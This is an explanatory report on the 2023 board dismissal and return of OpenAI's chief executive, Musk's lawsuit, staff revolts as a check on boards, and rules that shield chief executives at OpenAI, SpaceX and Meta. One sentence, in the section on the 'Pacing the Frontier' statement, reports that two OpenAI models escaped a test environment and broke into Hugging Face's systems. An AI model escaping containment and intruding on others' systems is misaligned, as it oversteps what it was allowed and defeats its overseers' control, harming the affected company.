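OpenAI's executives also met the board and told it that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. This is a defensible statement of a charity director's duty, though many people found it shocking. The charity existed to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and closing a company could serve that purpose if the company were reckless enough. Sutskever could imagine such circumstances but was sure that OpenAI was not in them. A lawyer also told Toner that the company might collapse and that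 she would breach her fiduciary duty if she did not resign immediately, but she refused to accept this.

By Sunday evening, November 19, the directors were choosing another interim chief executive. Over the next 14 hours, Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree on "a configuration", but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it did not work. He offered to "just walk away" if that would help. Murati answered that the directors were convinced he had to go. She added that they "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, the human-level or better AI that OpenAI was trying to build). Altman asked why they had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back.

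The texts also show that Murati had rehired Altman and that D'Angelo knew. As interim chief executive, Murati could hire people, but only the board could give Altman his old job back. That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Murati told Altman she hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

On Monday, November 20, Microsoft said it had hired Altman and Brockman, and more than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to join them. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever signed too. Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that they were "close to having the board resign".

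Sutskever said he changed sides because he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed". Judging by a text from Lightcap about the cost of buying out the staff, he owned about $4 billion of vested OpenAI shares, but he testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were still three of the four directors, so his switch did not legally restore Altman. They could have kept Shear as chief executive for as long as they were willing to run whatever company remained.

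They settled instead, agreeing late on Tuesday, November 21, San Francisco time, to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

Altman and Microsoft had some influence over who joined the new board. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes a text thread in which Nadella, Scott, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and Altman discussed candidates. Scott firmly rejected Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. None of the four had a vote on the appointments. McCauley was uneasy about Taylor because Altman had proposed him as a director months earlier. She recalled that Taylor himself had pointed out then that he had known Altman for a long time. Sutskever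 said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of either newcomer.

### Altman's account and the law firm's review

According to Quartz, Altman testified in May 2026 that the dismissal was an "incredible betrayal" that blindsided him, and that the directors gave him little justification beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming. He rejected the testimony that depicted him as dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Asked whether he always told the truth, he conceded that there had probably been times in his life when he had not, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He defended his character in general terms, and the published accounts of his testimony do not include an answer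 to each of McCauley's six incidents.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, Good Morning America reported. It delivered its findings in March 2024, but OpenAI published only a summary.

WilmerHale concluded that the previous directors had acted in good faith and within their broad discretion, and that the cause of the dismissal was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, security or the company's finances. It also criticised how they had carried out the dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, they had moved on a shortened timetable, given key stakeholders no notice, made no full inquiry and not let Altman respond to their concerns. They had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

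According to the summary, Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Good Morning America took this to mean that his removal was not warranted, which is a stronger claim. Conduct that mandates removal leaves a board no reasonable alternative. Directors may dismiss a chief executive for much less, including lost trust, and the firm accepted that these directors had the right to dismiss Altman.

OpenAI has never published WilmerHale's conclusions about the separate allegations. The summary does not show, for example, whether Altman misreported the legal department's view of GPT-4 Turbo, or whether the firm thought he had lied to anyone. The statement that safety was not the cause is also hard to interpret alongside McCauley's list. It may mean that the directors did not think any product was dangerous, which fits her testimony, but readers would be wrong to conclude that safety oversight had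 nothing to do with the dismissal. Zilis testified that her greatest worry about the affair was that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Musk sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their leadership roles, undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure and send up to $150 billion to the charity. If he had won, a judge could have removed Altman, which the board had failed to do, at the request of a man who owned a competing AI company.

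David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, came closest to addressing the dismissal directly. He testified that a nonprofit's board may fire a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. He also said that if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that none was required, the directors should not have tolerated that conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But he was told to assume those facts, and the trial did not establish them.

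On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They did not rule on the merits of his claims, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and said she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

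Lawyers in the case used the events of 2023 mainly to test Altman's credibility. The jury was not asked whether the board was right to dismiss him or whether he had deceived the board. Altman kept his job, and the case made a great deal of evidence about the dismissal public, but no court has ruled on that evidence.

### Why the dismissal failed

Poor preparation is the best-documented explanation for why the dismissal failed. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters". He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", which may have been the most damaging misjudgment. The directors did not check second-hand allegations or secure a successor who would defend their decision. The Market Basket directors, by contrast, had a law firm investigate first.

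The OpenAI directors had a reason to hurry. They believed Altman had already tried to push one of them off the board, and every extra interview raised the chance that he would learn of their plan to remove him. But the need for secrecy before the vote does not explain their silence afterwards. Once Altman knew, they could have published the complaints that rested on their own experience, such as those about the start-up fund and the ChatGPT launch, without naming Murati.

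There is much less evidence that bad legal advice was to blame. *Still Watching Tasha McCauley's Deposition?*, a short AIChief item summarising The Verge's trial coverage, says the testimony suggested poor guidance but did not establish whether the directors had consulted a lawyer about the dismissal. The old board did have advisers, whom WilmerHale interviewed, but their advice is not public. The dismissal was never overturned on legal grounds, so better legal advice would have helped mainly with timing, evidence and communication.

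The board's reasons for dismissing Altman were strong enough in law, since a board does not need to show misconduct, but they were less convincing as a case to put to employees. Much of the memo was hearsay, and its main source thought Altman should stay. Still, three former directors confirmed that the board had not known about ChatGPT's launch, and a board cannot do its job if it cannot trust its chief executive's reports. The directors did not share their reasons with employees, who therefore could not judge them. Murati pressed for a fuller justification that weekend and later said that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

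It is also possible that no amount of preparation would have been enough. The best evidence is Sutskever's reversal. He knew the case against Altman better than anyone, had wanted him gone for a year and, by his own account, never learned anything that changed his mind. He reversed himself because he thought the company would not survive otherwise. A fuller announcement might have won over some employees, and a firm successor might have kept others, but neither would have removed the threat to the company that led him to change his vote. The directors' mistakes probably made their defeat faster and more complete, but avoiding them might not have changed the result.

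## How staff loyalty can undo a dismissal

A board can take away a chief executive's authority in one vote, but it cannot make the staff keep working. In many industries this matters little, because the company still owns its mines, shops or patents. But in 2023 OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers, and much of its own value lay in about 770 people who knew how to build the next model. Karen Brenner of New York University told Confino that if "the talent pool walks out the door", it "calls the whole enterprise into question".

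Neither those employees nor the investors had a vote on who sat on the board, though at an ordinary company the investors could have replaced the directors. The staff gained more influence than the investors by threatening to leave together, because a mass departure would have left the directors in legal control of a company with little left in it.

### The letter and Microsoft's offer

The staff made their threat to quit in a letter to the directors. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported an early count of more than 500 signers. By the end of Monday, November 20, three days after the dismissal, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

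The signers called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and demanded that the board appoint two new independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", reinstate Altman and Brockman, and then resign. Nobody knows how many staff would have left, and the threat quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* was partly hedged. The staff wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, and then that they would do so "imminently" if the board refused.

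Within two days of sending the letter, the staff had most of what they had asked for, although D'Angelo kept his board seat and Hurd did not get one.

Microsoft made the threat by 700 people to resign easier to believe by offering every one of them a job, since otherwise they would all have needed to find new ones at once. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers draw up papers for a new company by November 18, the day after the dismissal. Microsoft was also prepared to take on the OpenAI shares of employees who moved, at an estimated cost of about $25 billion. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* attributes that estimate to one of OpenAI's co-founders, while The American Bazaar attributes it to Microsoft. The estimate averages more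 than $32 million per employee, though a few large holders would presumably have received much of the money. The staff's letter mentioned only the jobs, so it is unclear how many of them knew about the plan for their shares.

Microsoft was also an unusually good place for the staff to go, because it already licensed OpenAI's technology and supplied its supercomputers, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). Another rival could have hired the researchers but would not have had the technology they had built. At Microsoft, they could have resumed much of the same work under Altman.

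Nadella testified that he made the offer because employees were already planning to leave, and he did not want them to start a separate company or scatter to other employers. Courthouse News reports that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from going elsewhere, including to Google or Musk's xAI. He also said he wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". But Toner testified that the offer made the staff's threat much more credible, gave Altman more leverage and "changed the calculus" for the directors about how to pursue the charity's mission.

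Her last point explains why the offer mattered even to directors who were willing to see OpenAI fail. A charity's directors can defend closing a company they consider reckless, but it is much harder to defend a decision that moves its staff, under the same chief executive, to a company that owes its duties to shareholders and that no charity controls.

### Why so many people signed

Many employees wanted Altman back for his own sake. Field reported that hundreds posted hearts online in a campaign for his return. Many also posted the phrase "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which refers to the staff rather than Altman. Some of the 747 people who signed had serious complaints about him, so the total doesn't show how many employees admired him.

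OpenAI's employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. They were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the dismissal put the deal in doubt in its final stages. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected no sale or a lower price, as The Loadstar relayed. The sale was back on track once Altman returned, and *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) put its size at up to $1 billion or possibly more. Spread evenly over 770 employees, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each, although former employees and other investors could sell too.

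The sale probably influenced many signers, but the evidence is circumstantial. The financial motive is also hard to separate from the fear that OpenAI would collapse. A collapse would have destroyed both the shares and the research, so someone who cared about only one of them would still have had reason to sign.

In much of the letter, the staff complained about how the directors had behaved, including the process behind the dismissal and the decision to replace Murati as interim chief executive within two days. Nadella could not get a clear explanation from the directors either. In *OpenAI's Unique Setup Led to Governance Debacle, Worker Revolt* (Hood, Hudson and Atkinson, 2023), Paul Washington of The Conference Board, a business research group, said the directors might have avoided the letter if employees had known more about who held power and how they used it. Better communication would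 have eased the anger, but it would probably not have helped with the share sale.

The evidence that peer pressure led employees to sign is weaker and includes no direct testimony. It is a reasonable guess, because the hearts and slogans were public and an employee who stayed silent while hundreds of colleagues posted them may have felt exposed.

The signatures of Sutskever and Murati are the best evidence that people signed the letter for reasons other than loyalty, since both had supplied the case against Altman. Sutskever signed even though the letter demanded his own resignation as a director. He wrote that day that he "never intended to harm OpenAI" and would do everything he could "to reunite the company" (Fortune, 2023). At the trial in May 2026, he called his reversal "a Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt to save the company.

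Sutskever still stood by his reason for supporting the dismissal when he later testified. According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, he said that a company cannot reach any grand goal if its executives lack correct information. He also criticised the other directors for accepting "legal advice that wasn't very good". His stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by then, so he had gained a great deal from the outcome, although he denies worrying about his shares at the time.

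Murati had complained to Altman in writing as early as September 2022 that "constant panic" over projects and goals was creating chaos, but she still signed first. At a conference in June 2026, she said she felt she had to act quickly once she realised the directors' decision might break the company apart, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not. Her remarks appear in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. She testified similarly in Musk's lawsuit, saying OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

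Murati was well placed to judge the danger, but she also added to it. When the person a board has appointed to run the company is the first to sign a threat to leave, other employees have good reason to think that the company will not hold together. Her texts suggest that senior people were also involved in the letter. Altman asked her whether it was time to send it to the board, and she answered that it "wouldn't matter". She later told Microsoft's Kevin Scott that Sutskever had signed "our petition". The letter was not purely the work of rank-and-file employees, though the messages do not establish who started it.

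### Why signing can pay for someone who does not care about the chief executive

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these motives combine. Suppose an employee has no opinion of the chief executive. The employee's shares will be worth $2 million if the chief executive returns, $1.5 million if a successor takes over and the staff stay, and $200,000 if the company breaks up. A large competitor has offered every employee a job with new shares worth $800,000, so if the company breaks up and the employee takes that job, they will have $1 million in total.

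If the staff keep quiet, each has $1.5 million. If they all threaten to leave, each has $2 million if the board gives in, or $1 million if it refuses and the company breaks up. When the two results are equally likely, the threat is worth $1.5 million each on average, the same as keeping quiet, so the staff gain from threatening whenever they think the board is more likely than not to give in. The table shows how that threshold moves when one assumption changes at a time.

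| Situation | Value of keeping quiet | Value if the board refuses | Chance of the board giving in above which signing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | $1.5 million | $1 million | 50% |
| No outside job offer | $1.5 million | $0.2 million | 72% |
| Outside offer makes up for all the lost shares | $1.5 million | $2 million | Signing always pays |
| 40% chance that the company breaks up even if staff keep quiet | $1.3 million | $1 million | 30% |
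| A trusted successor keeps the shares at $1.9 million | $1.9 million | $1 million | 90% |

If an outside company fully replaces the shares that staff would lose by leaving, even a board that is certain to refuse their demands cannot deter them, because they lose nothing if it refuses. Microsoft was preparing to do roughly this. Fear that the company will collapse also makes staff more willing to sign, and it can be self-fulfilling, because each person who prepares to leave gives the others more reason to sign.

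A single employee faces a slightly different choice. One signature among 700 will rarely decide anything, so ending up on the wrong side matters more. Suppose being one of the few who signed a failed letter costs an employee $50,000 in lost prospects, and being one of the few who refused to sign a successful one costs $20,000 in strained friendships. Signing is then the better choice for anyone who is more than about 71% sure that most colleagues will sign. Almost nobody can be that sure at the start, but almost everybody can be once 500 of 770 people have signed. The same staff could therefore end up with nearly everyone signing or almost no one, depending on who signs first.

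Before it dismisses a chief executive, a board can reduce the risk that staff will undo the decision by making it worth more to them to stay. It can choose a successor they trust, get investors to agree that a share sale will go ahead whoever is in charge, or offer retention payments. It has less control over job offers from other companies.

The example leaves out pride, friendship and belief in the mission, any of which could outweigh the money. It also assumes the staff would carry out their threat. At OpenAI, some of the 747 employees who threatened to leave might have stayed if the board had held out another week, especially those who would have lost the most by moving.

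### Dismissals that staff did not reverse

Revolts like OpenAI's are rare. Yaron Nili, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, told Hood and colleagues that such a swift and strong move by employees was "almost unheard of". Rebecca Givan, who studies labour relations at Rutgers University, said the 2014 protests that returned Arthur T. Demoulas to Market Basket were a precedent.

Workers at the Market Basket supermarkets could not take the company's value to a competitor, and no company had offered to hire them as Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's staff. They won by stopping the stores from earning money while customers shopped elsewhere. Staff can therefore undo a dismissal without rare skills or an outside offer if they can make it expensive enough for the people with the power to reverse it. In 2014 those people were the relatives who sold their shares to Demoulas and his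 sisters.

When another board dismissed him in 2025, the staff did not bring him back. His sisters now sided with the directors, so he had no group of tired owners to buy out. The directors had also heard about the planned walkout in time to prepare for it.

Eldon Klaassen's dismissal from Allegro, the software company he had founded, also stood. One of the directors took over the same day, so the staff never spent a weekend without a clear leader. Allegro's revenue had fallen far short of its projections, and employees are less likely to believe that only the founder can keep a company valuable when it is doing badly under him.

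Three dismissals at two companies suggest that a long-serving leader's popularity is not enough to undo a dismissal, though three cases cannot establish a rule and neither company was much like an AI developer. In both dismissals that lasted, the directors had planned the change and had the backing of someone with money or votes. OpenAI's directors had done little planning, and the people with money wanted Altman back.

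OpenAI's staff has grown since then, to about 10,500 on LinkedIn in July 2026, and a larger staff is harder to organise over a weekend. Employees have also had chances to sell shares. In one sale they received $6.6 billion in total, and about 75 people sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to Parameter's *75 OpenAI workers hit $30 million jackpot in pre-IPO share sale*. People who have already sold that much can better afford to lose the rest, so they might be calmer about a dismissal or more willing to resign over one.

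An outside rescue would also cost far more than in November 2023. By May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, about ten times as much as then. If employees still held the same fraction of the company, replacing their shares would cost nearly $250 billion. A competitor could still hire the hundred researchers it wanted most, and losing them might frighten a board almost as much as losing the whole staff.

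### Staff as a check on directors and managers

A staff walkout can be justified. If a board under pressure from investors dismissed a chief executive for refusing to release a dangerous model, the staff might be the only people able to reverse the decision in time. They would also know more about the model than directors who meet a few times a year. Any arrangement that prevented walkouts would also remove this protection.

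Employees have also put pressure on their own managers. In 2026, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist US military pressure for looser limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, so the signers were opposing a deal their employers might have wanted.

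A larger group, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on July 28, 2026. They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" that progress. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

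The signers described a coordination problem much like the one in the example. Each company is under pressure not to slow down alone, even if many of its staff would prefer that all the companies slow down together. People from rival companies signed the statement, which was not about keeping or removing a leader.

It also carried much less force than the OpenAI letter. The signers set no deadline and did not threaten to resign. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. In 2023, 97% of OpenAI's employees signed the earlier letter. On the newer letter's first day, 267 of its 1,134 signers chose to stay anonymous, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Some of them may have worried about their careers.

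The drafters softened the text to attract more names. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, complained that it understated the danger, while thezvi thought the vagueness was deliberate and worth it. The statement is a weak test of whether staff can restrain their managers, because many managers agreed with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and both companies endorsed it.

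Staff who want more caution have a harder task than staff who want their chief executive back. In the example, a successful letter raises the value of each employee's shares by $500,000. Suppose the same staff instead demanded that the company delay a profitable model, and the delay cut the value of each employee's shares from $2 million to $1.7 million. Each would lose $300,000 if the letter worked, and more if the board refused and the company broke up. Some would accept that loss, but probably fewer than 97%.

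Resignations by one or two people have less effect. TIME reported that Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, left in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman acknowledged the criticism and said the company had more to do. OpenAI disbanded the team that Leike and Sutskever had led, and Leike moved to Anthropic.

Automation may weaken staff pressure of every kind. According to Nolan, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase. If a company can keep developing its models with fewer people, a mass resignation will do it less damage. That would make it safer for a board to dismiss a popular chief executive, but also for a chief executive to ignore the staff.

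## Supermajority rules and founder shares that protect a chief executive

A company's charter or bylaws can prevent a vote to dismiss the chief executive from succeeding, whereas a staff revolt can reverse a dismissal after the board has voted for it. OpenAI has reportedly raised the proportion of directors needed to dismiss its chief executive. SpaceX has moved the decision from its directors to the holders of a class of shares that Elon Musk controls.

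### OpenAI's two-thirds rule

OpenAI adopted new bylaws in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. They require two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors to agree to dismiss the chief executive, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026). Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. Shopifreaks, an e-commerce newsletter, was summarising an analysis that came out during the trial, by Musk's expert witness David Schizer.

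According to that account, Schizer calculated that Altman needed only two other directors on his side to keep his job. This does not match the rule as Shopifreaks describes it. OpenAI Group's board then had seven voting members, Altman and six people who did not work for the company. A two-thirds vote of those six would take four votes, so three of them would have had to oppose a dismissal to block it. Schizer's figure fits a rule that counts all seven members, because a dismissal would then take five votes and Altman and two allies could have blocked it.

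If the rule counts only non-employees, it made little difference at first. The nonprofit's board had eight members, including Altman, so a simple majority was five votes. Altman could have blocked a dismissal with three allies. Under the new rule he still needed three, because losing his own vote cancelled out the benefit of the higher threshold.

The board has since grown. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, would join both boards. In September the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its own board only. If nobody has left since, OpenAI Group has nine voting directors, eight of them non-employees. Two-thirds, rounded up, is six votes whether it is counted from all nine directors or only the eight non-employees, so Altman needs three allies to prevent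 a dismissal. Under a simple majority of all nine directors he would need four.

The table shows how the numbers change with the size of the board, if the rule counts only non-employees.

| Non-employee directors | Votes needed under the two-thirds rule | Votes that block a dismissal | Votes needed under a simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (May 2026) | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 (one vacancy on the current board) | 5 | 3 | 4 |
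| 8 (current board) | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

A single vacancy can decide whether the chief executive is dismissed. If five of the eight non-employee directors want a dismissal, they are one vote short, but if one of the three opponents resigns, five of seven is enough.

The effect of a recusal (a director stepping aside because of a conflict of interest) depends on whether the bylaw requires two-thirds of all directors in office or only two-thirds of those who vote. Under the first rule, stepping aside has the same effect as voting no. Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to a September 2026 review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring. If both stepped aside, removing the chief executive would take the votes of all six remaining directors under the first rule, but only four under the second.

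The protection a supermajority bylaw gives also depends on the vote needed to amend it. If a simple majority of OpenAI Group's directors can amend the bylaws, five of the nine could repeal the two-thirds rule and then dismiss the chief executive by simple majority. To prevent this, a company has to require a supermajority for the amendment too.

### How the OpenAI Foundation can get around the rule

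The OpenAI Foundation can avoid the two-thirds rule by changing who sits on OpenAI Group's board. It appoints and replaces the Group's directors through a special class of stock called Class N. Under agreements that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured in 2025, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval before it creates any other stock that votes on directors. The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to weaken its Class N rights. Not For Private Gain's list of decisions that require this notice does not include replacing a director, so the Foundation could presumably do that quickly.

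Suppose again that five of the eight non-employee directors want to dismiss Altman. All five also sit on the Foundation's 11-member board, where they need six votes if it decides by simple majority. Two Foundation directors have no vote at OpenAI Group: Christiano, and Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee that can halt model releases. If either joins the five, the Foundation can remove one of Altman's supporters from the Group's board. The five are then enough of the seven remaining non-employee directors to dismiss him.

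If four of the Group's directors support the plan instead of five, it needs the votes of both Foundation-only directors, Kolter and Christiano. The Foundation also has to remove two opponents from the Group's board, so that the four supporters make up two-thirds of the remaining six non-employee directors. With three supporters the plan fails, because they and the two Foundation-only directors have only five of the Foundation board's 11 votes. The Foundation's power to remove directors therefore lowers the requirement from six of the eight non-employee directors to four, if both Foundation-only directors agree.

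Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards, so a Foundation vote would mostly be the same people voting again under a lower threshold. That helps if a majority is determined to remove the chief executive but is a vote or two short under the higher threshold, but not if most of the shared directors have grown too close to the chief executive to see a problem.

The shared membership also makes the plan awkward to carry out. The bylaw reportedly excludes Altman from the count at OpenAI Group, but he has a vote on the Foundation's board and a right to notice of its special meetings. A director who loses a seat at OpenAI Group also stays on the Foundation's board unless the Foundation's directors remove them there too. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws let a majority of the nonprofit's directors remove a director, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors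 had no say over Sam Altman*, but the Foundation's bylaws may have changed since.

The attorneys general tried to make the boards less alike by requiring in their agreements that OpenAI have, within a year of the October 2025 restructuring, a second director who, like Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment appears to meet that requirement. Without Christiano, the Foundation's board would have had ten members and needed six votes, so five supporters from OpenAI Group's board would have needed Kolter's vote. Now either Kolter or Christiano can provide the sixth vote.

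The Foundation might not know when to act. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group, and as of September the Foundation had no chief executive of its own. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that it was the business that "ensures safety". Part-time directors without staff depend largely on the company for information, as the directors did in 2023.

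If the directors acted over safety, they would have an unusually clear duty to rely on. OpenAI Group's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets that phrase, so it is unclear whether it covers dismissing a chief executive for mishandling safety.

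A stock market listing could change this arrangement. OpenAI is reportedly planning one in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Foundation will keep its powers. The Foundation can refuse any change that weakens those powers, but most of the directors who would make that decision also sit on the board of the company that wants to list.

### Whether a higher threshold prevents mistakes

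OpenAI's 2025 rule would not have prevented the 2023 dismissal, even though a higher threshold is supposed to protect the company from a hasty board. All three non-employee directors voted for the dismissal, and the new rule would have required only two of them. It would not have required Ilya Sutskever's vote, which decided the matter under the old rule. The new rule protects a chief executive when the outside directors are divided, but in 2023 they were united, poorly prepared and in a hurry.

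Leaving employees out of the count also excludes directors who report to the chief executive and so have an obvious reason to side with them. In 2023, Altman and Greg Brockman made up a third of OpenAI's board. OpenAI could have excluded employees from the count without raising the threshold.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each of eight non-employee directors decides independently, with a 70% chance of supporting a justified dismissal and a 30% chance of supporting an unjustified one. If five votes are enough, the board approves 81% of justified dismissals and 6% of unjustified ones. If it needs six, it approves 55% of justified dismissals and 1% of unjustified ones. Requiring the sixth vote prevents most of the mistaken dismissals, but the board then fails to act in nearly half of the cases where it should.

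Real directors talk to one another and see the same documents, so they tend to be right or wrong together. That weakens both effects. If all eight have read the same misleading memo, requiring a sixth vote adds little protection.

How much the trade-off matters depends on whether it is worse to wrongly dismiss a chief executive or to wrongly keep one. A board can reverse a mistaken dismissal, as OpenAI's did within five days, although the company may lose staff and investors in the meantime. If the board keeps the wrong chief executive and others copy a dangerous model as a result, it cannot take the model back. That gives a company that describes its own technology as potentially catastrophic a reason to keep the threshold for removal low and improve the process in other ways, such as an outside investigation before the vote.

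The best argument for a supermajority rule is that a dismissal backed by a larger majority is harder to undo. If dismissal takes six votes, one or two directors can later back down without reversing the decision. But without the rule, a board can still seek six votes when it has time and act with five when it does not.

Protection from hostile investors is a weaker justification for the rule at OpenAI, because investors cannot appoint the Group's directors. The rule mainly protects the chief executive from people the Foundation chose. It also gives the chief executive more reason to care about appointments, since he needs only three reliable allies among the eight to block a removal. Not For Private Gain argues that a majority of the current directors have business ties to OpenAI or interests in the AI sector that could affect their judgment, though this does not show that any of them would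 protect Altman.

Supermajority rules have become less common at large companies. In 2024, the shareholder adviser ISS found that just over a third of S&P 500 companies still had them, according to Shopifreaks, which adds that most governance organisations see them as a way to entrench management. Most such rules apply to shareholders' votes, for example on changing the charter, so the figure is only a rough guide to how unusual OpenAI's rule is.

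### Why only Musk can dismiss Musk

SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI developer, in February 2026, so the rules for removing SpaceX's chief executive now also determine who runs a major AI business. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public holds Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and insiders hold Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and the right to elect a majority of the board.

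SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted in *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026), allows Musk to be removed as chief executive, chairman or director only with the approval of a majority of the Class B votes, "voting separately as a class". Musk holds about 94% of the Class B shares, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, so he could block his own removal even if every other shareholder and director wanted it.

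Reports differ on Musk's share of all the votes at SpaceX. Fortune (2026) put it at 79%, with 42% of the equity, while Mint put it at about 85%. Mint's figure includes about 1.3 billion Class B shares that he has not yet earned. He will own a billion of them outright only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. The rest depend on market values and on data centres in space. He must also remain employed at SpaceX to earn any of them, but he can vote them now. He could therefore vote against his own removal with shares that he would presumably lose if he were removed.

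Neither figure matters much for removal, because only Class B votes count. Musk could sell most of his shares and keep his position. A Class B share becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an outsider, so each sale reduces the number of Class B shares. Suppose Musk holds 94 of 100 Class B shares. If he sold 87 to outsiders and the other holders kept their six, he would still have a majority, with seven of the remaining 13.

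Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told Wang and Binnie that the removal clause is "not common", since controlling founders usually rely on their power to replace the board. Musk also has that power because his Class B shares elect most of the directors. The removal clause adds protection for the short period after directors have voted to dismiss a founder and before the founder has replaced them.

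### What directors can still do at Meta

Meta, which develops its own AI models, gave super-voting shares to Mark Zuckerberg and other early holders before it listed in 2012 as Facebook. Zuckerberg's votes still let him decide who sits on the board. But Wang and Binnie explain that in structures of this kind, the directors normally keep the formal power to dismiss the chief executive.

Suppose Meta's directors learned that Zuckerberg had hidden alarming test results for a new model. They could dismiss him at a meeting, with immediate effect. He could then use his shareholder votes to replace them, and the new directors could reinstate him. In the meantime, an interim chief executive could delay the model, preserve the records and inform regulators. Zuckerberg would have to reverse the decision in public and find people willing to join the board and vote for his return.

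At SpaceX, the same vote would not remove Musk, even temporarily. The directors could question him, object publicly or resign, but he would still be in charge of the staff and the computers while they did so.

The Meta board's formal power to remove the chief executive is still a weak check. Directors who owe their seats to a founder are unlikely to use it over an ordinary disagreement, because they would expect to lose their seats if they did. The power is most useful in an emergency, when even a few days' delay is valuable, or if the founder is too ill to respond. Removing it would therefore do serious harm in an emergency, though it would make little difference in a normal year.

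### What Texas law and limits on lawsuits add

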